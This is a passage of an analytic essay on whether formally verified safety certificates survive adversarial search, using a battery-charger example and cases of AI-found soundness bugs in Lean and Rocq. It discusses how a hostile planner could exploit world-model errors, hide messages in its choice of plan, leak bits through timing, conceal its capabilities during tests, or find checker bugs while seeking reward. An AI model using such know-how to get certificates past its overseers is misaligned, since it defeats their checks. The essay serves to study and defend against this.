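| An untrusted search | The model, the specification and the checker | What the developers rewarded it for, and whether a second, independent checker accepts its proofs |

### When one error is enough

A low average error in the tests gives some protection against the extremal effect, as long as the plan doesn't rely too heavily on conditions that the tests rarely covered. But an adversary can choose the conditions where the model is worst. Suppose the tests covered a million combinations of state and action evenly, and the model is always wrong in ten of them and right in the rest. Its average error is 0.00001, low enough for the framework's 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps. An adversary who knows the ten combinations, and can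 reach them at every step, can still build a plan in which the model is wrong at every step.

The average therefore no longer matters. The assessor needs to know whether any plan $P$ is both certified and harmful,

$$\exists P:\ \text{certified}(P)\ \text{and}\ \text{harmful}(P)$$

and whether an adversary could find it.

Random testing is a poor way to rule this out. Suppose one certified plan in a million is harmful. The probability that $N$ random tests include at least one such plan is

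$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N$$

The chance of seeing at least one error is about 1% in 10,000 tests and 99.995% in 10 million, so engineers who run 10,000 tests would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Nobody will run 10 million charges on real cells, but an attacker with a better simulation than the engineers' could try that many charging schedules on a computer.

A directed search needs far fewer tries than a blind one. A padlock with six wheels of ten digits each has a million combinations, and a thief who tries them blindly needs about half a million attempts on average. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, 60 attempts are enough. Similarly, if cells run a little hotter than predicted as a schedule gets closer to a harmful one, an attacker can follow the rise in temperature to find it. Someone who already knows why the thermometers missed short bursts of heat may not have to search at all.

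The engineers can use directed search as well. At level 4 of the framework's scale for verifiers, an automated tool chooses each new test based on how the system responded to earlier ones. At level 5, the tool also examines the system's internal states. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that, without a strong guarantee against it, an adversary could always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. In the extreme case, they note, someone could have planted a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. That person could use it at the first attempt, even if years of testing had failed to find it.

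Fixing errors one at a time also reduces the average harm more than it reduces the harm an attacker can do. If the charger's model has 100 equally serious errors and the engineers correct 99 of them, the average harm from a randomly chosen plan falls by 99%, but an attacker who can find the last error can still do as much harm as before.

Redundant parts have a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two independent components each fail once in $n$ uses, both fail only once in $n^2$ uses. Two such thermometers that each miss one overheating in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. But if both are slow to react, an attacker can use bursts of heat too short for either to detect, so failures that were independent in ordinary use happen together.

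### Whether a planner without hostile aims is an adversary

Some alignment researchers think that planning is enough to create an adversary. In many designs for AI agents, one component scores predicted outcomes and another searches for the actions with the highest score. If a few strange plans get very high scores by mistake, a good search will tend to find them, even if its only objective is a high score.

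The alignment researcher Alex Turner agrees about the mechanism but attributes the problem to the agent's design. Turner imagines one child who wants to do whatever their mother would rate as working hard, and another who wants to work hard. As the first child gets cleverer, they find more ways to raise the rating that are unrelated to work, while the second has no reason to look for any. Turner doubts that anyone can build an evaluation that withstands a powerful search, and concludes that people should build agents that do not search for inputs that fool their evaluation.

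Critics of this view reply that an agent's values may have flaws that only show up after training, and that the agent will then exploit them when it plans. Turner's supporters answer that an agent's values can have a flaw without giving the agent any reason to seek it out. They argue that an agent that values diamonds would study geology and would have no particular interest in objects that its concept of "diamond" includes by mistake.

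That dispute depends on how people will build future agents, but a safety proof already has the structure Turner warns about, in which one program proposes plans and another accepts or rejects them. The framework is meant for AI systems whose values nobody can vouch for, so it can't rely on giving the AI better values instead. Turner also considers an evaluation with a maximum score, and expects many bad plans to reach the maximum as well as good ones. This directly challenges Dalrymple and colleagues, who want specifications that a plan can satisfy completely. Such a specification reduces the optimization pressure, but it can't exclude a bad plan that already passes.

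A proof checker has an advantage over the evaluations that Turner criticizes, because only a bug could make it accept an invalid proof. Many proof-search programs are also built so that a bad guess, such as an AI's suggestion of which case to examine next, wastes time but doesn't make the result wrong. Turner's objection therefore applies mainly to the world model and the specification.

Whether an optimizer without hostile aims behaves like an adversary depends on which flaws it can detect. Any search that benefits from a bug in the checker or a loophole in the specification may find it, because both are part of the formal problem. A search that has only the charger's equation cannot detect how the equation differs from a real cell. It will drift towards errors that make a schedule look faster, but without knowledge that the equation leaves out, it cannot select a schedule *because* it destroys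 the cell.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also disputes the label "adversarial", arguing that it is much broader than the other three categories and is defined differently, since the others describe statistical relations and this one describes agents. This makes it hard to show that the four categories never overlap. The post suggests dividing the adversarial category, for instance by separating cases in which an agent corrupts the information that reaches the people in charge. Manheim agreed that the category was less clear than the others and needed more work. In a later paper on systems with several agents, Manheim argued that their failures are all failures that a single agent could also have, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

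This fits the charger example, where every adversary relies on some ordinary error in the equation, so an assessor doesn't need a separate theory of adversarial errors. The suggested division is still useful, because checking where the data came from can catch a supplier who creates a new error by tampering with the logs, but not one who knows about the slow thermometers and exploits an existing error.

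### Telling an adversarial failure from an extremal one

Suppose a certified schedule has ruined a cell by pushing it into untested conditions. The engineers can ask whether whoever chose the schedule would have chosen the same one if real cells had behaved differently and the world model had stayed the same. An optimizer whose only inputs are the equation, the 60 °C limit and an instruction to minimize charging time would have returned the same schedule in either case. With $P$ for the plan and $M$ for the model, this means

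$$\Pr(P \mid M, \text{world}) = \Pr(P \mid M)$$

If the equation holds, the failure is extremal. If the choice depended on how real cells behave, and whoever made that choice was pursuing another goal, the failure is adversarial.

Nobody can change the chemistry of real cells to find out whether the planner aimed at the equation's error, so the engineers need indirect evidence. They can start by checking what information the planner had, since a program with access only to the equation could not have aimed at the error, while a language model trained on thousands of battery papers could have.

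They can also check how much charging time the plan gave up. Under the equation, it is best to start with a high current and reduce it later, as the schedule that opens at 233 amperes does. A schedule that applies 131 amperes until the cell is 45% full and 210 amperes from then on has the same predicted peak temperature, 59.8 °C, but takes 781 seconds instead of 695. There is no reason to give up 86 seconds when searching for speed, but someone who wanted to ruin the cell would do so because metallic lithium forms more easily at high currents in a fuller cell.

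A schedule's speed is limited evidence about the planner, because a clumsy optimizer might return a slow schedule by accident and a careful adversary would choose a harmful schedule that is also fast. For a better test, the engineers can use a simple, trusted optimizer to produce schedules with the same predicted speed and peak, then run both sets on test cells. If the suspect planner's schedules ruin 6 of 20 cells and the trusted optimizer's ruin none, the planner is probably using information that isn't in the model. An adversary that recognizes the test can still behave well during it.

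After an extremal failure, the engineers can restrict the current to the tested range or test higher currents. If the failure was adversarial, they also have to assume that the planner has found other errors in the model. They then have to stop using the planner or take away its ability to choose.

### Whether the verifier gets the accurate model

Dalrymple and colleagues treat the possibility of a dangerous AI as evidence that accurate world models are feasible, because such an AI could carry out its plans reliably only in a predictable world.

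But the accurate model may exist only inside the planner. Let $M$ be the verifier's model, $W$ the planner's better one and $S$ the specification. The plans the verifier has to worry about are

$$\{P : P \text{ satisfies } S \text{ in } M \text{ but violates } S \text{ in } W\}$$

The planner can look for these plans because it has both models, but the verifier cannot because it has only $M$. So if a planner can reliably carry out dangerous plans, that is also a reason to expect it can find errors in the verifier's model.

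A dangerous plan may also require much less knowledge than a safety proof, just as a burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window while the owner has to check them all. An AI can also correct its course along the way, without having predicted every step in advance.

One way to close the gap would be to extract the planner's better model. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, even a defender of the framework was not optimistic about doing this with a black-box system. The alternative is to build a readable model from the start, with help from AI. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, describe a version in which language models close to human level write the world model and people verify it line by line. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann warns against fully automating this work, because a scheming AI could leave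 errors in the model, and would instead use narrow AI systems to assist human experts. However, the narrower these assistants are, the more information the planner may have that they lack.

Developers could also narrow the gap by limiting the information available to the AI that does the searching. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a theorem-proving AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker. Such a system would have little information about the outside world. It could find proofs about the charger, but its only information about how lithium behaves would come from the equation. This is a good defence when the plan already exists and only the proof is missing. It is less promising when people want the AI to invent something, because a useful battery design may depend on chemistry missing from the model.

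In the same online discussion, a critic argued that the world model would have to be nearly as smart as the AI. For example, to approve useful computer programs and reject those with unknown security holes, the model must be able to tell them apart. The critic argued that making the model more cautious doesn't help, because if it can't tell them apart, it has to reject everything. A defender replied that the model needs to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for the outputs the AI may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling its users. The defender added that, with a detailed model of the human body, it might be possible to prove that a drug is harmless even if the AI that designed it knows many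 things the model leaves out.

The critic answered that safety variables can depend on almost anything in the world, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything. That is true of a specification such as "no human comes to harm", but much less so of "no cell exceeds 60 °C", because a cell's temperature depends only on the heat that enters and leaves it. The defender's examples are all well-isolated systems like this one. They show that a narrow model can be enough for such systems, but give little reason to expect the same for an AI that can influence people and markets. The proof about PocketFlow doesn't have this problem, because it covers every request an AI could make, however much the AI knows.

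A verifier's ignorance is also less dangerous if its model is sound. If the model specifies only that a cell's resistance is between 0.002 and 0.003 ohms, the verifier can assume the higher value. It will then reject some good schedules, but a planner with more precise information still can't get a harmful one past it. If a probability bound is too loose to justify using a policy, davidad writes, the policy stays in its box and the result is "a flop rather than a foom", meaning a failure to be useful instead of a runaway AI. But if an unsound model puts the resistance at exactly 0.002 ohms when it is really 0.0025, the verifier will pass schedules that a planner with better information can identify as harmful.

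### The limit on what the AI may discover

Ammann restricts the approach to AI systems "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles in silico", meaning by computation alone. That still includes formidable systems, and Ammann mentions AI that can exploit human psychology, copy itself out of its data centre, or do research and improve itself without human help.

The limit is there because a planner that discovered new physics could act through effects that nobody knew to model. According to Kolly and Segerie, the defenders consider it enough to model quantum chemistry and everything above it, because an AI that passed the check would be very cautious and so unlikely to attempt risky physics experiments, and the check would stop it from interfering with those at a laboratory such as CERN. This argument holds only if the specification keeps the AI away from such experiments.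 A model without the relevant physics can't predict what would go wrong, so the check wouldn't detect the danger in an experiment that the specification allowed.

The capability limit also covers fewer of the model's errors than it may seem to, because it only concerns the gap between existing science and the truth. The gap between a practical world model and existing science is usually much wider. The charger's equation, for example, has three fitted constants and omits lithium deposits, ageing and differences between cells, all of which battery engineers know about. A planner could therefore do great damage using only textbook chemistry.

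An assessor would also need evidence that a given AI is below the limit. That evidence would probably have to come from tests of what the AI can do, so the proof would depend on the kind of testing it was supposed to replace. A capable system with its own goals might also conceal its abilities during those tests.

### Restricting the planner's choice

If 1,000 schedules pass the checker and are equally fast, the planner's choice among them carries about 10 bits ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$). A hostile planner could choose a schedule that exploits an error in the model or passes a message. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only solution, along with the proof that it is safe. The planner could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which leaves it at most one bit of influence.

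Most real problems have many solutions, and davidad suggests several ways to deal with them. If solutions differ only in the order of their parts, a fixed sorting rule can reduce them to one. If sorting is too hard, users could ask a hidden solution questions, such as what to do next, after proving that every equivalent solution would give the same answer. If the solutions behave differently, developers could prove a limit on the number of distinct behaviours and keep the AI's influence to about 2 bits per day. That is 730 bits a year, enough for about 90 characters of plain text. If there are too many behaviours even for this, the AI would have to choose almost at random among correct plans, and developers would try to bound how far its choices depart from an average over all of them.

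Limits of this sort could make the average error relevant again. Suppose one in a million of the plans in a random draw is harmful. If the planner can make no plan more than $2^k$ times as likely as it would be in that draw, then

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le 2^k \times 10^{-6}$$

The risk is at most two in a million when $k$ is 1 and about 0.1% when $k$ is 10. When $k$ is 20 bits, the planner can pick out a single plan in a million, so the limit no longer provides any protection.

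$k$ should limit every choice, not just the average. Dalrymple's suggestion for the hardest case uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average over the plans the AI might return. A planner with a divergence of one bit could choose a harmful plan almost 7% of the time and otherwise imitate the random draw. An assessor should therefore ask for a limit on how strongly the planner can favor any one plan.

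Requiring a unique answer can also make another Goodhart effect worse. Asking for the fastest certified charging schedule, with a rule for breaking ties, leaves a hostile planner no choice. But that schedule opens at 233 amperes and is the one most exposed to the model's errors outside the tested range. It would be better to ask for the certified schedule closest to an ordinary logged one, or to pick one by public lottery. Both methods take the decision away from the planner without selecting so strongly for speed.

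The restrictions are hard to meet. To prove that a schedule is the only solution, the planner has to rule out every other schedule, which can be much harder than showing that one schedule is safe. A commenter under Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would allow proofs of both soundness and uniqueness, and how anyone could construct a sound model of human psychology. Another commenter's rough answer was to assume that people can withstand a certain number of hostile bits, and to stop using the AI before it has sent that many. As the commenter admitted, nobody knows the right number, and the AI could leak more information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.

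In a discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, Dalrymple expected that penalizing needless complexity and biased choices would reduce the risk of hidden messages to an acceptable level, and hoped to fund an experiment to test this by the end of 2025. A critic replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving information out, which adds no complexity. The critic also doubted that a system free to help in ways nobody had considered could be unable to do harm in such ways.

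Dalrymple agreed that the approach would most likely fail by producing an AI that does nothing. He thinks some valuable tasks would still be possible under the restrictions. For example, robots could install solar panels without hurting animals or damaging buildings, and talk to people only from a highly structured script.

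## What happened when verified systems were searched hard for failures

The largest body of evidence about how real guarantees hold up under attack comes from software. Engineers have been proving programs correct for decades, and other people have spent years trying to make those programs fail. The earlier examples did not test real guarantees, because the charger and its dishonest supplier are invented and the planners that exploited learned models did not have to prove anything.

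A verified program's world model consists of assumptions about everything outside the code. For example, an online shop might prove that its server never confirms an order before saving it. The proof would assume that the compiler translates the program faithfully, that the operating system has really written the data when it reports success, that the network can lose messages but not alter them, and that the processor behaves as its manual describes. Together with the specification and the checker, these assumptions form the trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on without proving it.

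Even the processor can differ from its model. Coopersmith (2026), in the mailing-list post *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, points out that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown. These two hardware flaws, public since 2018, let programs read memory they should not have had access to, because real processors did things that their models left out.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

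*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote showed which. This works only if each program has a single correct output, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined and ensure that the output never depended on 52 others for which the standard allows several results.

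"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 bugs were reported to 11 development teams. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others incorrectly. One of them was CompCert, whose core, including its optimization stages, has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

Six of CompCert's eight wrong-translation bugs were in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof. The other two were in its model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit a number that must fit in 16 bits in the real instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions that no PowerPC can execute, but the next program in the chain rejected them, so the error did not silently produce wrong programs. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the optimizing stages, where every other compiler they tested had some. By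 early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find a wrong translation.

This is good evidence for the proof, because Csmith was designed mainly to find errors in optimizing stages. The evidence is incomplete, since Csmith wrote no programs with floating-point numbers, strings or dynamic memory. LLVM, a heavily tested but unverified compiler, also came close to the verified one on random programs. In a run of a million, the share it translated wrongly fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. The proof is worth more when someone chooses a program to cause an error, because it covers programs that a random generator would almost never write.

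### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They keep copies of data on several servers, which is hard to do correctly because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and a server can crash at any moment. For more than eight months, the researchers read the code, simulated faulty networks and disks, and checked whether bugs found in one system also occurred in the others.

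The researchers found 16 bugs. None was in the proved protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, even though the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs. They had found many such bugs in reports about unverified systems.

Eleven bugs involved the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Verdi's shim treated the result of a single network read as a whole request. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Verdi also erased its old backup before the new one was on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

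Three of the eleven appeared only when one server had fallen far behind the others. At about 200 missed requests, the catch-up message no longer fitted into the receiver's buffer. At about 2,500, it was too large for the network to send. With these two problems fixed, a server more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the leading server by exhausting part of its memory. The code that crashed was generated from a proved function, and the proof was valid, but its model assumed that memory never runs out. This is an example of the extremal effect, because the assumption holds for ordinary delays but fails for an enormous one.

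Two bugs were in specifications. One was that IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the property part of their guarantee, but a user who expected it would have relied on something nobody had proved. The other bug was that a test condition in a Chapar client was always true.

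The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them could make the tools accept an incorrect program.

The faulty parts were typically a few hundred lines long, whereas an operating system has millions. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs. But the study by Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' own code and excluded operating systems, hardware and the core of the verifiers, so it can't show that the rest of the trusted base was sound.

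### A compression library that AI wrote and AI attacked

By 2026, AI could both prove software correct and search it for failures. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. In a March talk, *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and Verified Programming*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), described how a general-purpose AI had translated the widely used compression library zlib into Lean and proved the result correct. De Moura presented the new library, lean-zip, with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

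In April, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break the verified library. The researcher deleted the proofs and documentation so that a Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up, then let the agent attack the library over a weekend. The agent ran 105 million automated tests in about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known flaws in zlib.

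The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found that a malformed archive could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs about it. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. That error had been in every version of Lean up to then.

The phrase "for every possible input" is also easy to misread. One of the library's main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers every input to the compressor below that size, but it covers the decompressor only on files that the compressor produced. It does not cover a file crafted by an attacker, which is the input a user of the library has most reason to worry about.

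### False proofs in Rocq and Lean

For safety certificates, faults in the checker are more serious. A proof assistant lets people or AIs build proofs with any tools they like, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step. If the kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, it will accept a proof of anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction.

In March 2026, a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, another proof assistant. Even a correct kernel would not rule out false proofs. A reply in the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct* (Coq is Rocq's former name) explains that users can corrupt the program's memory while it runs, which can make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

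Release notes published on 22 July (Lean, 2026) describe a bug in Lean's kernel that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run hostile code in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator runs the untrusted code in a sandbox, extracts only the finished proof as plain data, and checks it against a trusted copy of the statement.

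Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation of how the proof got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check, but the week-old version Kumar used skipped an unrelated one. The proof was arranged so that the old nanoda would accept the part Lean never inspected. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers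 posted a fix an hour later and released a repaired version the same day. In the release notes, they added that the bug could also get past Comparator, and advised anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug in nanoda a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered around the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

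Lean's August release notes list fixes for three soundness bugs besides the two from July, and one of the three could also get past Comparator. In September, the Lean project reported fixing three soundness issues that AI adversarial testing had found. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel*, people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Also in September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a false proof that needed no kernel bug. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, the security firm found a text-handling function whose mathematical definition and compiled code gave different results for an extremely large input. Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code. With that option on, the mismatch yields a contradiction, from which any statement can be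 proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

This is the same kind of fault as in the charger. The definition models what the compiled code does and is wrong in a range where nobody normally uses it. The fault was easier to detect than a kernel bug because Lean can print the assumptions that a proof uses, and the list for this proof included the extra trust in the compiler. An assessor should ask for that list with every certificate. The developers merged a fix for the memory error behind the disagreement about three hours after the report, and removed the disagreement itself five days after the report.

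### The share of failures and their number

The table sorts these searches by what the searchers were trying to break.

| Search | Target | Faults found in a proved part | Faults found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2011 (CompCert only) | Compilers, mainly the optimizing stages | None | Six in the front end, two in the processor model |
| Fonseca and colleagues, 2017 | Whole systems, including the proved protocols | None | Eleven involving the shim layer, two in specifications, three in tools |
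| kirancodes.me, April 2026 | The library's code | None | One in the runtime, one in the archive reader |
| Rocq, March 2026 | The checker | Not applicable | Seven ways to prove a falsehood |
| Kumar, July 2026 | The checker | Not applicable | One in Lean's kernel, one in nanoda |
| Trail of Bits, September 2026 | Found during a code review | Not applicable | One mismatch between a definition and compiled code |

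It would be easy to conclude from the first three rows that hard search drives failures into the assumptions. But the same pattern would appear without any search pressure. If a system has $p$ faults in the part that engineers are about to prove correct and $a$ faults in the assumptions, the share of faults in the assumptions is

$$\frac{a}{a+p}$$

Suppose a server has 90 faults in its protocol code and 10 in its shim, so the shim's share is 10%. If the engineers then prove the protocol correct and fix the faults this exposes, $p$ falls to zero and the shim's share rises to 100%. The server is now much safer, although the shim still has 10 faults. So finding all 26 faults in those rows outside the proofs is mainly evidence that the proofs worked.

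None of these studies tested whether optimization raises the absolute number of failures. That would require keeping the trusted base fixed, collecting certified results from a weak search and a strong one, and counting the false results in each group.

A directed search of a proof checker's kernel finds existing bugs more often than ordinary use does, and so produces more false proofs. Lean reported more than 250,000 installations in June 2026. People had used it for years without reporting the bugs that came out that summer, some of which had been there since the earliest versions. Once people and AI models went looking, they found several within two months. A long clean record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about what a directed search will find.

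The harder case is a search that finds failures while aimed at something else, such as earning a reward for accepted proofs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, notes that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers. Max considers it unclear whether OpenAI's staff searched for all of them on purpose or whether a model stumbled on some while trying to earn reward in training. If a model did find some that way, that would be the direct evidence missing from the table. Kumar's proof, by contrast, was deliberate. Max writes in a comment that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to help launch a company built on a rival checker, and that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it cheated.

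Max wins the $256 bet if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of an important result that passes Comparator but is wrong, and experts need at least 48 hours to discover the error. Max expects this because laboratories have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects AIs to find and exploit more bugs, but thinks experts will notice quickly. A false proof has to look normal however it is inspected. The Collatz proof did not, because Lean's front end rejects its malformed definition when someone writes it out as ordinary source code, before it reaches the kernel.

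Thomas's argument is plausible for famous problems, since experts would closely check a claim to have refuted the Collatz conjecture. Nobody will check the ten-thousandth certificate for a charging schedule as closely. Proof length also matters. Thomas is confident about auditing short proofs but worries about an exploit buried in a very long one, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

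Friendly searches for failures reduce later ones because developers fix what the searches find, but a fix protects only the people who install it. Nanoda's developers had already repaired their checker when Kumar published, but the old version still accepted the proof.

### Whether clever search affects only speed

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple hoped that AI heuristics "can only affect the checker's computational cost and not its correctness". Dalrymple also wants the checker to have a formal proof, and argues that this does not cause an infinite regress because people can verify it by hand in a proof assistant such as Lean.

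The Collatz case is consistent with this, because Lean's kernel had no such proof. The case also supports the advice. Mario Carneiro and others are writing lean4lean, a version of the kernel that they are verifying in Lean itself. It had the same bug because the developers had copied its handling of the relevant definitions from the official kernel. This is one of the last areas that lean4lean's proof does not yet cover, and completing a correct proof there would have exposed the missing check. Some verified checkers already exist, including Candle, which Kumar co-authored.

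But a search can affect the verdict in ways that a proof about the checker's logic does not cover. Hulin's bug and the warning about Rocq both involve hostile code running in the same process as the checker. A verified checker would be just as exposed to such code, unless its proof also covered the memory it runs in. The remedy is to accept only a certificate file from the search and check it on a separate machine. Even then, the checker depends on a compiler, a runtime and a processor. A checker written in Lean would have used the runtime in which Claude found the memory error.

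The answer about the regress also doesn't remove the need to trust Lean. A kernel bug could in principle have let someone "verify" a faulty checker. But this risk is much smaller than the one from certificates. People would verify the checker once, before any powerful search begins, and honest people proving a true statement are unlikely to run into a bug that took an AI or an expert to find. An untrusted search goes through many candidate certificates and may keep one because it passes. If developers let the same AI write both the checker's proof and the certificates, they lose this advantage.

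Using several checkers helps for a similar reason. Lean's developers maintain a public collection of independent kernels and argue that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program generated by Csmith, which suggests that independent programs seldom share a fault. But nobody had selected those test programs to fool two compilers at once, as Kumar's proof fooled two checkers. A second checker still forces an attacker to find a second bug, unless its code was copied from the first.

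Even a perfect checker on perfect hardware would make Dalrymple's claim true only for a given plan. When the AI also chooses the plan, a stronger search can make the certificate less reliable even though the checker is still correct, as with the schedule that opens at 233 amperes.

### From software to batteries and drivers

In six years of processor time, eight months of expert work and 105 million test runs, nobody found a logical fault in the proved parts. That strength should carry over to physical systems. Software faults clustered in the small layer between the verified code and everything else. For the charger, the equivalent layer consists of the thermometers, the pump and the electronics that turn a requested current into a real one, and an assessor should look hardest there.

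In other ways, software is the easy case. Claude's tests of the compression library ran at about 1,500 a second. At 12 minutes per charge, the same number of tests on a single battery would take about 2,400 years. A false proof can also be withdrawn within three days with only some embarrassment, but an overheated cell is permanently damaged.

Errors in a model of a physical system are also harder to repair than errors in a model of software. When a definition and its compiled code disagree, developers can change either one. They can make the program fit the model, publish it within hours and rerun every old proof overnight. If cells heat up faster than the equation predicts above 200 amperes, engineers can't patch the cells to match it. They have to correct the equation, which takes weeks of new measurements, and in the meantime recall or restrict every charger that uses a schedule certified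 with the old one. People are even harder to model because, unlike a compiler, they change their behaviour in response to the plan.

Safety margins work better for physical models than for proof checkers. The error from a wrong cooling rate has a physical limit, which a fixed margin can cover, whereas a single bug in a proof checker's kernel can yield a proof of anything, so no margin protects against it.

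## Strengthening the guarantee before deployment

Overheating permanently damages a cell, so the engineers have to deal with the equation's errors before anyone uses the charger. They can widen the world model, weigh several competing models cautiously, limit how strongly the optimizer selects, or search for the errors directly.

### Widening the model

A sound overapproximation is a world model that allows everything that can really happen, and usually more besides. Write $M(P)$ for the set of outcomes that the model allows for plan $P$, $r(P)$ for the real outcome, and $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of plans that the optimizer can produce. The model is sound for those plans if

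$$r(P) \in M(P) \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

A certificate shows that everything in $M(P)$ meets the safety specification. If the model is sound for every plan in $\mathcal{P}$, every certified plan is therefore safe, including one that the optimizer finds after a trillion attempts. The optimizer may still pick the plan for which the model is least accurate, but the certificate already covers that inaccuracy. This blocks all four Goodhart effects, but we still have to show that the model is sound.

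For the charger, the engineers can replace the heating value $RI^2$ with an interval that extends some percentage above it. More heat always means a hotter cell, so the verifier only has to solve the equation for the top of the interval. The table shows the highest constant current that keeps the cell below 60 °C.

| Heating may exceed the equation by up to | Fastest constant current | Charging time | Time lost |
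|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 178 amperes | 708 s | None |
| 5% | 171 amperes | 737 s | 29 s |
| 10% | 165 amperes | 764 s | 56 s |
| 20% | 154 amperes | 818 s | 110 s |
| 50% | 130 amperes | 969 s | 261 s |
| 100% | 105 amperes | 1,200 s | 492 s |

A 5% interval may be sound up to 180 amperes, where the engineers have data, but it would be too narrow at 233. In the earlier example, side reactions released an extra 20 watts at currents above 200 amperes, which is 18% of the predicted heating at 233. The interval therefore has to be wider above 180 amperes, where the engineers have no data. If chemists can show that side reactions never release more than 40 watts at any current the charger can deliver, the engineers can allow for an error of 5% at every current, plus up to 40 watts of extra heat above 180 amperes.

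In this model, the schedule that opens at 233 amperes could reach 71 °C, so it fails. The fastest schedule that passes opens at 180 amperes, tapers to about 147 and takes 726 seconds, 31 more than the original winner. Higher currents are still allowed, but the optimizer doesn't select them because the certificate would have to cover the possible extra heat, which would add more time than the higher current saves.

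The 40-watt limit has to come from chemistry, because an interval fitted to the logs is no more informative about 233 amperes than a single fitted value. A model can also be very useful without being sound. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, and an error only loses it an occasional point. A safety certificate needs a proven limit on the error, which nobody has produced for this model.

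Even a sound model can be too imprecise to be useful. Much current verification of programs and small neural networks relies on abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with ranges. If a variable $x$ lies between 0 and 10, a range calculation puts $x - x$ between −10 and 10, even though the result is always 0, because it doesn't track that both terms are the same number. Over thousands of steps, these errors can add up until the model rules out almost nothing. A commenter under Kolly and Segerie's account of Dalrymple's plan raised this worry about software, asking whether a conservative model would output "maybe a zero-day" (an unknown security hole) whenever a program did something outside a simple model.

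### Sets of probability distributions

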